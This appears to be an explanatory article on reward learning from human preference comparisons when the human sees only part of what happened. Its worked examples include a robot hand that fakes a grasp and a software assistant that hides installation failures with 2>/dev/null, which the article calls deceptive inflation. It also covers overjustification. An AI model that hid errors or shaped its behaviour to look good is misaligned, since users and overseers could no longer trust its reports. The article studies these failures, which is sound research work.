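# Asking questions in reward learning when the human and the robot know different things

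## Learning a reward by asking questions

In reward learning, a machine infers what a person wants from her behaviour or her answers, so nobody has to write down the objective in advance. One of the simplest methods is to show her two examples of behaviour and ask which she prefers. After enough answers, the machine has an estimate of what she values. Researchers call the learning system "the robot", whether or not it has a body, and the person who answers "the human". Most reward learning methods assume that the human knows what happened in the behaviour she is judging.

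A robot can learn the wrong behaviour if the person comparing its attempts misjudges what it did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp items. Evaluators watched clips of its attempts and said which looked better. The robot ended up placing its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) retells the case with a ball as the object: evaluators sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour. The OpenAI researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They did not report how often evaluators were wrong, so the case shows that this failure can happen but not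 how common it is.

The evaluators wanted the right thing, a grasp, but mistakenly believed they saw one. The same method worked well when the video showed everything that mattered. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time. The researchers had also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and OpenAI described the result as much less elegant.

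### From an answer to a reward

A state is everything about the world at one moment that bears on the task. For the robot hand it includes the positions of the fingers and the object in all three dimensions, one of which a flat video conveys poorly. A trajectory is the full sequence of states in one run of behaviour, together with the robot's actions. The reward is a number for each state that says how good the state is for the human, and the return, written G, is the total over the trajectory. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write it as

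G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R(s₀) is the reward of the first state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A policy is the robot's rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each possible action. The robot wants a policy whose trajectories have a high return on average. Its difficulty is that R is in the human's head.

To find out, the robot can use a preference query, which *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) defines as a set of trajectories from which the human picks her favourite. The set usually contains two trajectories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues), the paper behind the OpenAI post, used clips one to two seconds long, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. A contractor could also call the clips equally good. If she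 couldn't compare them, she could say so, and the researchers discarded the query. This last option does little to prevent the robot-hand problem, because a person who thinks she sees a grasp has no reason to use it.

The robot then needs an answer model: the probability of each possible answer, given a hypothesis about the reward. The standard choice treats the human as Boltzmann-rational, which means that she tends to choose the better option, and does so more reliably the larger the difference in value. For two trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂,

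P(first preferred) = σ(β · (G₁ − G₂)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability, and the parameter β sets how closely the human's choices follow the returns. If two trajectories have returns of 3 and 1, the human picks the first with probability σ(2), about 0.88, when β = 1, and σ(1), about 0.73, when β = 0.5. If the returns are equal, the probability is 0.5 for any β.

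Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule by assuming that people's choices are on average within some fixed margin of the best one, and that nothing else is known about those choices. Psychologists and economists use the same rule. Lang and colleagues say it is false of real people but keep it as an optimistic simplification, reasoning that real answers will probably cause at least as much trouble as answers that follow the rule.

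The formula above is a full-view answer model, which assumes that the human judges what really happened, because G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the true trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues state this assumption when they describe their system as fully observable. It is easier to overlook in the work of Christiano and colleagues. They add up the estimated reward over the robot's own observations and actions, while the human sees a short video, and their formula has no term for a difference between the two. For many tasks this does no harm. With 700 answers from a human rater, their robot performed nearly as well on all the simulated robotics tasks as one that had the true reward from the start.

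The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after each answer. It multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a robot carrying coffee across a desk has two hypotheses about the human, that she is in a hurry or that she wants the cup kept away from her laptop. With β = 1, the robot shows her a short route over the laptop and a longer one around it, and she picks the longer one.

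| Hypothesis | G, short route | G, long route | P(she picks long) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 3 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Protects the laptop | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

One answer raised the robot's probability for the laptop from 50% to 86%. A second answer of the same kind would raise it to about 97%. If she had picked the short route, the robot would have assigned a probability of about 77% to the hurry.

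The same arithmetic can lead the robot to a wrong conclusion when the human has misread the scene. Suppose the robot starts with a 90% probability that she values a real grasp and a 10% probability that she values a hand hovering in front of the object. It shows her a clip of a hovering hand, which looks like a grasp, and a clip of a hand that plainly misses, and she picks the hovering clip. Neither hand holds anything, so under the grasp hypothesis the two returns are equal and either answer has probability 0.5. If the returns under the hovering hypothesis are 2 and 0, her answer has probability 0.88. After ten such answers, a robot with a full-view answer model puts about 97% on hovering, even though her answers were sensible and the robot calculated correctly.

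Allowing for careless answers does not fix this. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a human answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption would lower the 0.88 to 0.84 and slow the drift towards the wrong hypothesis. But random errors cancel out over many queries, while an illusion of depth pushes every answer the same way. Fixing the problem requires a belief-aware answer model, in which the human judges what she believes happened.

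### Why the robot chooses its questions

A human who picks one of two options gives the robot at most one bit of information, and often much less. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) identifies this as the main weakness of comparisons relative to demonstrations, which show the robot what the person does at every step. Answering also takes time. Watching a clip takes seconds, but some questions require the person to physically try something. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) studies assistive robots such as exoskeletons, where the person must try a new setting of the device for every comparison. Park and Collins allow two minutes per comparison, so 200 queries take more than six and a half hours.

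A query drawn at random may waste the human's time. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If the robot shows her two routes that both reach the goal, one over the rug and one around it, her answer reveals her preference about the rug but not how much the goal matters. Once the robot knows that preference, more pairs of this kind are useless. A query can also ask for a finer distinction than the human can make. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. To split the range in half, it asks whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but she cannot tell the two speeds apart, so her answer is close to a coin toss. The robot also doesn't need to distinguish between two reward functions that rank every trajectory the same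 way, because they call for the same behaviour. The selection method in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) skips questions that would only tell such functions apart.

Robots commonly score the available queries and ask the one with the best score. One such score is information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Whether choosing queries works better than asking random ones depends on the setting. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), chosen queries made better use of the data than random ones in both tasks tested. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward estimates side by side and asked about the clips on which the estimates disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. In *Subspace Inference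 Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), choosing queries helped three ways of representing the robot's uncertainty but not a fourth, while the paper's proposed method did about as well with random queries.

The result that casts the most doubt on choosing questions carefully comes from language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of their own replies. Picking the pairs by the model's uncertainty gave no consistent gain over picking them at random, and it made each training cycle take about twenty times as long. They tested only one selection rule, and other models supplied the preference labels, so they did not have to weigh computing time against a person's patience. Careful selection has less to add when random pairs are already varied and labels are easy to get, which they are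 not when a person wearing an exoskeleton has to supply them.

Any method that scores queries by what their answers would reveal has to use the answer model to predict those answers. A robot that is wrong about what the human can see will therefore misread her answers and misjudge which questions are worth her time.

### What each side may not know

The human may miss part of the state, as happened with the robot hand. This is the main case in what follows, and it can arise without a bad camera angle. Lang and colleagues give the example of a user who rates a chatbot's reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages the chatbot consulted. Short clips also hide things. When Christiano and colleagues trained a robot on human answers to play the video game Qbert, it never got past the first level, and they suspected that clips of a second or two were too confusing to judge.

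She may instead see everything but be unable to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where she can read every line but may lack the skill to tell whether the proof is correct. She may also have the skill but not pay attention. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee and pays little attention to how close the mug comes to someone nearby. A second camera would have helped with the hand, but it would not help with the proof, and a reminder of what to look at would probably help more with the mug.

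She may also be wrong about what would happen next. Her mistake can concern the dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to another, or the robot's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a mistake about abilities with two roads to the same destination. The shorter road runs along the edge of a cliff, and the other keeps well away from it. A human who expects the robot to drive flawlessly prefers the cliff road, which is the better choice for a flawless driver. If the robot that learns from her answer drives less well, it may go over the edge. She can see both trajectories in full, but she is wrong about what could happen when the robot drives, which neither trajectory shows.

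Finally, the human may know things that the robot doesn't. She always knows the reward, and researchers model this as an assistance game, in which the two share a reward that only the human knows at the start. But she may also know facts about the environment, such as that the hall floor is freshly waxed. If she rejects every route through the hall for that reason, a robot that doesn't know about the wax may conclude that she dislikes the hall. Lang and colleagues study the case where the human lacks information, and discuss it alongside this reverse case, where the learning algorithm lacks it.

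### Questions about preferences and questions about facts

Lang and Forré split the return in a way that helps to keep the two apart. They describe each trajectory by its features, which are the properties that matter to the human. To get the return, they multiply how strongly each feature is present by how much she likes it, then add up the results. A trip with the coffee might have two features, the number of minutes it takes and whether coffee is spilt. If she counts −1 for each minute and −5 for a spill, a three-minute trip without a spill has a return of −3, and a one-minute trip with a spill has a return of −6.

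A robot can ask about facts, such as whether the coffee spilt, or about preferences, such as whether a spill is worse than two minutes' delay. A sensor might answer the factual question as well as a person could, but no sensor can settle the preference question. The human may also find it hard to answer. Lang and Forré note that she may know every feature of a trajectory and still be unable to put a number on its worth. Preference questions can also be about single features instead of whole trajectories. In simulations in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the robot learned the true reward much faster when feature questions were added to comparisons.

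Park and Collins build the separation into their method. One model learns from measurements to predict what a given device setting does to the wearer. Another learns from her comparisons to estimate how much she values those outcomes. A new device would then change the first model but could leave the second as it was. They have tested the method only on simulated users, and it relies on measuring the outcomes after each trial.

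An answer to the usual preference query reflects both what the evaluator values and what she believes happened. When she says that one clip of the robot hand is better than another, her answer depends on how much she values a grasp and on whether she thinks there was one. The full-view answer model assumes she knows whether there was.

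## How a partial view changes the model of an answer

The robot can put the human's belief into its answer model. Lang and colleagues do this by replacing one term in the full-view formula, the trajectory's return, with the return she expects given what she saw. Without this change, the robot learns to make its behaviour look good to her, even when other behaviour would be better.

### The belief-aware answer model

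An observation function O maps each state to what the human sees in that state. When the world follows a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T, she sees the sequence O(s₀), O(s₁), …, O(s_T). In the robot-hand case, each observation is a frame of video. A hand closed around the ball and a hand hovering in front of it are different states with the same observation. The same state always produces the same frame, but she can't tell from the frame which of the two states produced it.

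B(s | o) is the probability the human gives to trajectory s after seeing the observations o. Lang and colleagues require only that these probabilities add up to one for each o, so she may be gullible, suspicious or wrong. As a special case, they describe an ideal human who knows the dynamics and starts with a guess about the robot's policy. After each new observation, she applies Bayes' rule, taking into account how likely each possible next state was and how likely that state was to produce what she now sees.

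Her belief determines the return she expects, which is an average over all the trajectories she considers possible:

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

The belief-aware answer model uses this average in place of the true return:

P(first preferred) = σ(β · ((B·G)(o₁) − (B·G)(o₂)))

If she sees everything, B puts all its weight on the true trajectory and the formula turns back into the full-view model.

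Suppose a real grasp has a return of 2 and anything else has a return of 0, and the clip of the hovering hand leaves her 90% sure that she saw a grasp. She expects a return of 1.8 from that clip and 0 from the clip of the plain miss, so with β = 1 she picks the hovering clip with probability σ(1.8), or about 0.86. If she instead valued hovering at 2 and a grasp at 0, she would expect only 0.2 from the hovering clip, because she thinks it probably shows a grasp, and she would pick it with probability 0.55. Picking the hovering clip is therefore evidence that she values a grasp. Ten such answers raised the full-view robot's probability that she values hovering from 10% to about 97%. With the same answers, a belief-aware robot assigns a probability of more than 99% to her valuing a grasp.

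This works only if the robot has the right B. If she had noticed the gap between hand and ball, and picked the clip because she likes hovering, the same calculation would mislead the robot in the other direction. The robot also has to know what she saw. Lang and colleagues consider this reasonable when software produces her view, because the software can pass the robot a copy. When she watches with her own eyes, the robot may know only how likely each observation is, so it has to average the choice probability over the possible observations.

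A probability for every possible trajectory is a lot to attribute to a person. The model becomes simpler if the return is a weighted sum of features, G(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …, with strengths φ and weights θ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

(B·G)(o) = θ₁ · E[φ₁ | o] + θ₂ · E[φ₂ | o] + …

where E[φ₁ | o] is the strength of the first feature that she expects after seeing o. The robot keeps her weights as they are and replaces the true features with the ones she expects. Take the trip with the coffee, where she counts −1 for each minute and −5 for a spill. If the cup has a lid and she thinks there is a 20% chance that some coffee spilt during a three-minute trip, she expects a return of −3 − 1 = −4. The robot needs to know about her 20%, but not how she imagines the spill happened. If a spill matters only near the laptop, the robot has to treat "a spill near the laptop"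 as a feature of its own, because separate probabilities for spilling and for being near the laptop don't determine how likely the two are together.

Lang and colleagues recommend expected features as the better starting point for practical work, since people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and Forré then look for methods that depend less on having a precise model of the human's beliefs.

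### Why she should judge whole trajectories

The human can change her mind about an earlier part of a trajectory after seeing a later part. In the first second of a clip, the robot hand may seem to hold the ball. In the next second, the hand rises and the ball stays on the table, so she knows the hand never grasped it. If she had rated each moment as it passed, she would already have given the robot credit for the first second.

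An example adapted from Lang and colleagues shows how much this can matter. A household robot starts in the nursery, the study or the hall. From the nursery it can go to the hall directly or through the study. From the study it always goes to the hall, and it stays there. The robot gets a reward of −4 for each step in the nursery, where it wakes the child, 1 for each step in the study, where it waters the plants, and 0 for each step in the hall. The human sits in the hall and cannot see into the nursery or the study. She thinks the robot is equally likely to start in either of those rooms, and that from the nursery it goes through the study half the time.

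At the first step she sees no robot and gives the nursery a probability of 50%. If she still sees no robot at the second step, it must have started in the nursery, because a robot that starts in the study would have come out by then. If the robot comes out at the second step, the probability of the nursery falls to one third. The values below are for a robot that did start in the nursery.

| Route | True return | Her judgement of the whole trajectory | Sum of her judgements at each step |
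|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery, study, hall | −3 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Nursery, hall, hall | −4 | −0.67 | −1.5 |

The two ways of judging rank the routes in opposite orders. If the robot asks her to compare whole trajectories but models her answer by adding up what she believed at each moment, it will predict the wrong answer. The question and the belief in the answer model have to cover the same stretch of time.

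Judging the whole trajectory lets her use everything she saw, and an ideal reasoner who does so gets closer to the true return on average. But a robot that ignores her belief won't necessarily behave better as a result. In this house, a full-view robot trained on her step-by-step ratings would take the better route, through the study. If it were trained on her judgments of whole trajectories, it would leave the plants dry and go straight to the hall, where its early arrival suggests it was probably never in the nursery. Lang and colleagues describe this as hiding bad luck, since the robot didn't choose where it started. A belief-aware robot could work out the true returns from the same comparisons.

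### What a full-view robot learns

Suppose the full-view robot has so many answers that it knows exactly how often she prefers each trajectory to each other one. To get from a frequency to a difference in returns, it undoes the sigmoid: it takes the logarithm of the odds and divides by β. Her answers follow the belief-aware formula, so the result is

(1/β) · log(P / (1 − P)) = (B·G)(O(s₁)) − (B·G)(O(s₂))

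The robot mistakes the right-hand side for a difference in true returns, so it learns the function G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)), up to a constant that doesn't affect its behaviour. G_obs is how good a trajectory looks to the human. The robot should look for the policy with the highest average G, an average Lang and colleagues write as J, but it looks for the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs.

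The derivation requires a deterministic observation function. If the same state can produce different observations, the frequency is an average of several sigmoids, and taking the logarithm no longer recovers a difference. The derivation also assumes that the robot can give any value to any trajectory. A robot that estimates a reward for each state, as Christiano and colleagues' robot does, may be unable to fit G_obs. In the house above, the human values going from the study to the hall at −0.67, the same as going from the nursery straight to the hall, because the two look the same to her. Staying in the hall throughout is worth 0. These three values imply a reward of −0.67 for each of the two rooms, and so −1.33 for the route through both, whereas her answers imply −3 for that route.

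The problem remains in newer methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues argue that DPO still maximises an implicit reward fitted to the human's judgements, so the effects of her partial view on those judgements carry over to the trained model.

She can't always prevent this by answering differently. Suppose a robot can leave a broken chair as it is, glue it, or screw it together. A glued chair looks like a screwed one but collapses when someone sits on it. Using screws gives the best result on average, but occasionally the wood splits and the chair is visibly broken. If she favours chairs that look repaired, the robot uses glue, which never leaves a chair looking broken. If she favours chairs that look broken, it leaves the chair alone. No way of answering makes it use screws. Lang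 and colleagues give the abstract version of this example.

They also prove that the problem disappears if she knows the robot's policy exactly and reasons perfectly, because her overestimates and underestimates then cancel out on average and J_obs equals J. She could even give correct feedback without observing anything, by working out how well the policy does on average. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but the result helps to locate the fault, which is that her beliefs about what the robot is likely to have done don't keep up as training changes its policy.

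### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the gap between appearance and truth with two quantities. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging over the trajectories a policy produces gives Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ for the policy.

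They then define two faults, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the human overestimates it more than she does the reference policy (higher Ē⁺) and it looks better to her (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if she underestimates it less (lower Ē⁻) but it does worse (lower J). Neither definition requires the robot to intend anything.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the human better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could report on the past week in fifteen minutes. If the student spends the full hour on it, the adviser learns more about the past week, but they have no time left to plan the next one.

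By their Theorem 4.5, if observations are deterministic, a full-view robot that goes wrong must show at least one of these faults. Let π* be a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and π_obs one that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from a single trajectory, for which E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. If the trajectory looks better than it is, E⁻ is zero and E⁺ is the whole difference. If it looks worse, E⁺ is zero and −E⁻ is the difference. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

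Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J

Replacing π* with π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side rises. The left-hand side must rise too, which means that Ē⁺ rises or Ē⁻ falls. If Ē⁺ rises, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If Ē⁻ falls, π_obs shows overjustification, because J has also fallen. The condition that π* does not maximize J_obs rules out ties, which matters because deceptive inflation requires a strictly higher J_obs.

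The theorem doesn't determine how large either fault will be, and "overjustification" covers more than long reports. Suppose the best option looks exactly like a disastrous one, so she gives both a low rating. The robot instead chooses a mediocre option that looks like a slightly worse one. She underestimates this option too, and the robot has made no special effort to show her anything. This still counts as overjustification, because she would have underestimated the best option by more. A false impression doesn't always mean a bad choice either, since Lang and colleagues also construct a case where the robot picks the best option and she overestimates it.

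### Installing software

The main worked example is a software assistant that installs two packages on a user's computer. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. This attempt succeeds with probability p, and is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The user sees only a log of messages.

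The assistant can also try to install CUDA with 2>/dev/null added to the command, which discards error messages. A success then gives the same log as before, but a failure adds nothing to the log. The user dislikes hidden failures, so each one reduces the return by an extra r. The true return is 1 if the assistant stops after the drivers, 11 if CUDA installs, −4 after a logged failure and −4 − r after a hidden one.

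When the log reports that the drivers are in place and has no message about CUDA, she can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. Let h be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. Her expected return for this log is

(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A failure that appears in the log looks as bad as it is, −4. Successes look the same either way, so the choice between the two kinds of attempt depends only on how a failure looks. Hiding it looks better when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means when

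h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r = 1, the full-view assistant hides its errors unless she is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. This threshold falls to 50% if r = 5 and 25% if r = 15. It does not depend on p.

Suspicion above the threshold leads to the right behaviour only when CUDA is worth attempting, which is when p is above one third. The table shows one case with p above one third and one with p below it, both with r = 1.

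| After the drivers | True average, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | How it looks | True average, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the assistant should install CUDA and log any errors, but hiding them looks better, so it hides them, which is deceptive inflation. In the second case, it should stop, but a wary user would read a silent log as a probable hidden failure. This leads to overjustification, where the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, to show that it is hiding nothing.

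When p is below one third, no level of suspicion from the user solves the problem. Attempting CUDA with errors hidden always looks better to her than stopping, by p(10 + h(5 + r)), because stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while a hidden attempt leaves it only on failure and otherwise shows her a success. A more suspicious user can therefore get the assistant to show its errors instead of hiding them, but she can't keep it from making pointless attempts.

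In a second example, the absence of a log message can mean success. The assistant installs the programming language Python, which adds 1 to the user's payoff, and may then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Installing NumPy adds 5, and a failed attempt subtracts 1. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful installation produces no message. A verbose setting also logs successes, but its long log subtracts r. If the user sees a log with no message about NumPy, she believes with probability q that it installed without one.

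With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the quiet installation has the highest true average, 3, against 2.5 for the verbose one and 1 for stopping after Python. But stopping looks to her as if it is worth 1 + 5q. If q is above 0.3, that is more than 2.5, so the assistant skips NumPy and she gives it credit for work it didn't do. If q is below 0.3, it installs NumPy and sends her the long log. It never installs quietly, because stopping leaves the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible failure. Lang and colleagues also tested both examples by training assistants on a simulated user's answers.

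### Treating her as less reliable

Modelling what someone believes takes a lot of information. A method that needs less keeps the true returns in the formula and gives her answer less weight when she is likely to be wrong. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, applies this approach to language models. Reward models often give too much credit to replies that are long or agree with the user, and too little to factual correctness. The paper attributes much of this to annotators who cannot judge the replies accurately, for example because they lack the knowledge. It adjusts the sigmoid formula, also called the Bradley–Terry model, according to how well an annotator's answer is expected to match her true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more value to qualities such as factuality than existing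 methods did.

One such adjustment gives each comparison its own β. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a language model reads the prompt, the replies and the human's answer, and estimates the probability that a cognitive bias affected her. The higher the estimate, the lower the β. Other methods use answers from a group of annotators. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* jointly estimates the rewards and each crowdworker's competence. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues object that the usual methods treat pairs on which annotators disagree the same as pairs on which they all agree.

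A lower β, like an allowance for careless answers, can't represent a mistake that goes the same way every time. For any positive β, σ(β · (G₁ − G₂)) is above 0.5 whenever the first trajectory is better, so lowering β moves the probability closer to 0.5 but never below it.

In the robot-hand case, a low β only slows the drift towards the wrong hypothesis, because the full-view formula gives the annotator's choice of the hovering clip a probability of σ(2β) if she values hovering and 0.5 if she values a grasp. With β = 0.1, ten answers raise the probability that she values hovering from 10% to 22%, and fifty raise it to 93%. Only β = 0 stops the drift, and then the robot learns nothing from the comparison. Ignoring comparisons in which annotators couldn't check the facts may still be worthwhile, because it gives more influence to the comparisons in which they could. This may be why the adjusted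 models in the workshop paper assigned more value to factuality.

A method can also allow for reversed answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to do it. One gives annotator k a probability q_k of reporting the answer that fits the model:

P(first preferred) = q_k · σ(G₁ − G₂) + (1 − q_k) · σ(G₂ − G₁)

One formula gives annotator k a probability q_k of reporting the correct preference, so if q_k is below 0.5, she usually reports the opposite. Another multiplies the difference in returns by a trust parameter that can be negative. An earlier method called Crowd-BT uses the first formula and can detect malicious annotators who reverse their answers and correct for them. But a person who misjudges depth in one camera angle is right about most other things, so reversing all her answers would introduce more errors than it fixed.

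The robot could instead set the trust parameter separately for each comparison. In the installation example, compare a hidden failure with a logged one and suppose that h = 0.5. If r = 1, the hidden failure is worse by 1 but looks better by 2, so the right parameter is −2. If r = 2, it is worse by 2 but looks better by 1.5, so the right parameter is −0.75. If r = 0, the two are equally good but the hidden one looks better by 2.5, so no parameter works. The right parameter therefore depends on r, which is part of what the robot is trying to learn. If the robot can choose any parameter for each comparison, it can explain any answer with almost any reward, so it learns almost nothing from the answers. To know when and by how much to correct the human's answers, it needs a model of what she sees and how she interprets it.

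Shared illusions are also hard to find by looking for disagreement. If all the annotators watch the same misleading clip, they will tend to agree, and each will look competent when the robot compares her answers with the others'.

A compromise is to let a person's reliability vary by feature. For example, she may watch where the mug is going but not how close it comes to someone. She then expects about the same distance in both trajectories, so distance has little effect on her choice.

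### When the robot also sees only part of the state

So far, the robot has known the true trajectory, even when the human didn't. A robot with a limited camera doesn't know it either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a robot that has to infer the state from its own observations. The robot learns a model of how states follow one another and what observations they produce, and uses it to update its belief about the state at every step. The reward is linear in features, so the robot averages the features over its belief, much as the belief-aware answer model averages them over the human's belief.

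The robot's learned model is inexact, so errors enter its belief at every step and can build up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that under certain conditions they stay bounded. One condition uses two measures of overlap, each between 0 and 1. κ_P is high if the next state depends little on the current one, and κ_Φ is high if different states tend to produce the same observations. The proof requires

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

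The expected error in the belief after t steps is then at most (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α) times the error that the model adds in a single step. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5, so the total never exceeds twice the error of one step. With κ_P = 0.5, α is 1.25 and the proof gives no guarantee. The condition is demanding because it holds when the effects of past events fade quickly, and some effects, such as a spilt cup of coffee, don't.

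Errors in the belief cause errors in the features, which cause errors in the estimated reward. One part of the bound on the final error shrinks as the human answers more questions about preferences. Another part comes from the robot's inexact model of its surroundings, and asking more of these questions doesn't reduce it. The bound also includes a smaller correction for data that barely distinguish some features.

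Zolnouri and Cayci compute the belief at each step from the observations up to that step, and don't revise it afterwards. In the house with the nursery, this corresponds to the column of step-by-step judgements, where the routes are in the opposite order to the one a human would give looking back over the whole trajectory. They also assume that the human's choices are based on the features averaged over the correct belief, which is the one the robot would have if its model were exact. This excludes a human who sees something the robot doesn't.

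For such a human, the robot has to average the probabilities of her choices, not the returns. Suppose she knows whether the hall floor is freshly waxed, while the robot gives this a probability of 50%. Suppose also that, for someone with nothing against the hall, the route through it is better than the alternative by 2 if the floor is dry and worse by 4 if it is waxed. She then chooses the hall with probability 0.88 if the floor is dry and 0.02 if it is waxed, so the robot should predict the average, 0.45. If it averaged the returns first, it would get a difference of −1 and predict σ(−1), about 0.27. With the correct formula, the robot can also learn about the floor from her answer. If it is already sure that she has nothing against the hall, her rejecting that route raises its probability of wax from 50% to 89%.

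## What the answers can reveal, and what they cannot

Even if a robot models the human's belief correctly and asks unlimited questions, it may not learn what she wants, because two different return functions can lead her to give the same answers. Lang and colleagues work out which return functions remain possible when the robot knows her belief about every observation. Lang and Forré repeat the analysis for beliefs about features and ask how much the robot needs to know about those beliefs.

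### Comparisons with a full view

If the human sees everything, unlimited comparisons are enough for the robot to work out which policy is best. The robot can invert the sigmoid to get the true difference in returns between any two trajectories. It can then set one trajectory's return to zero and calculate every other return relative to it. The resulting return function differs from the true one only by a constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues take this result from a 2023 paper by Skalse and colleagues.

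The robot may still not know the reward of each state, but it doesn't need to. Suppose a robot always carries coffee from the same kitchen to the same desk, and someone adds 1 to its reward for every metre it moves towards the desk and subtracts 1 for every metre it moves away. Without discounting, these extra amounts add up to the same total on every route, so the human's choices and the best route stay the same. This is an example of potential shaping, which under the usual technical assumptions changes all returns by the same constant.

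### Comparisons with a partial view

In one example, the robot hand has three possible trajectories: a grasp, a hover and a plain miss. The grasp and the hover produce the same clip, which leaves the human 90% sure she saw a grasp. Her beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory.

| Clip | Grasp | Hover | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a grasp | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
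| Plain miss | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by different lists of returns can give the same expectations, B·G:

| Return of grasp | Return of hover | Return of miss | She expects from the grasp-like clip | She expects from the plain miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes to the returns that don't affect her expectations. Here it consists of all multiples of one change, which adds 1 to the return of a grasp and subtracts 9 from the return of a hover.

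The belief-aware robot in the earlier example became more than 99% sure that the human values a grasp, but it had only two hypotheses to choose from. If it had also considered the last row of the table, it could never have ruled that row out. Each answer has the same probability under the first row as under the last, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both rows by the same number, and their ratio stays the same however many answers the robot gets.

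Trajectories that pass through the same states have related returns, which also makes some changes in the kernel impossible. The household robot example shows how this can help. The robot has four possible routes, and the matrix Γ counts how often each route visits each room.

| Route | Nursery | Study | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery, study, hall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nursery, hall, hall | 1 | 0 | 2 |
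| Study, hall, hall | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hall, hall, hall | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With discounting, later visits would count for less. Multiplying Γ by the rewards of the rooms gives the returns of the routes. The image of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some choice of rewards can produce. In this house, the first and last rows of the table add up to the same visits as the two middle rows, so the first and last returns must add up to the same total as the two middle returns.

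From the hall, the human can't distinguish the two middle routes. She gives the nursery route a probability of one third and the study route two thirds, so her expectations would stay the same if the return of the nursery route rose by 2 and that of the study route fell by 1. But this change breaks the rule, so no rewards can produce it, and the robot can rule it out.

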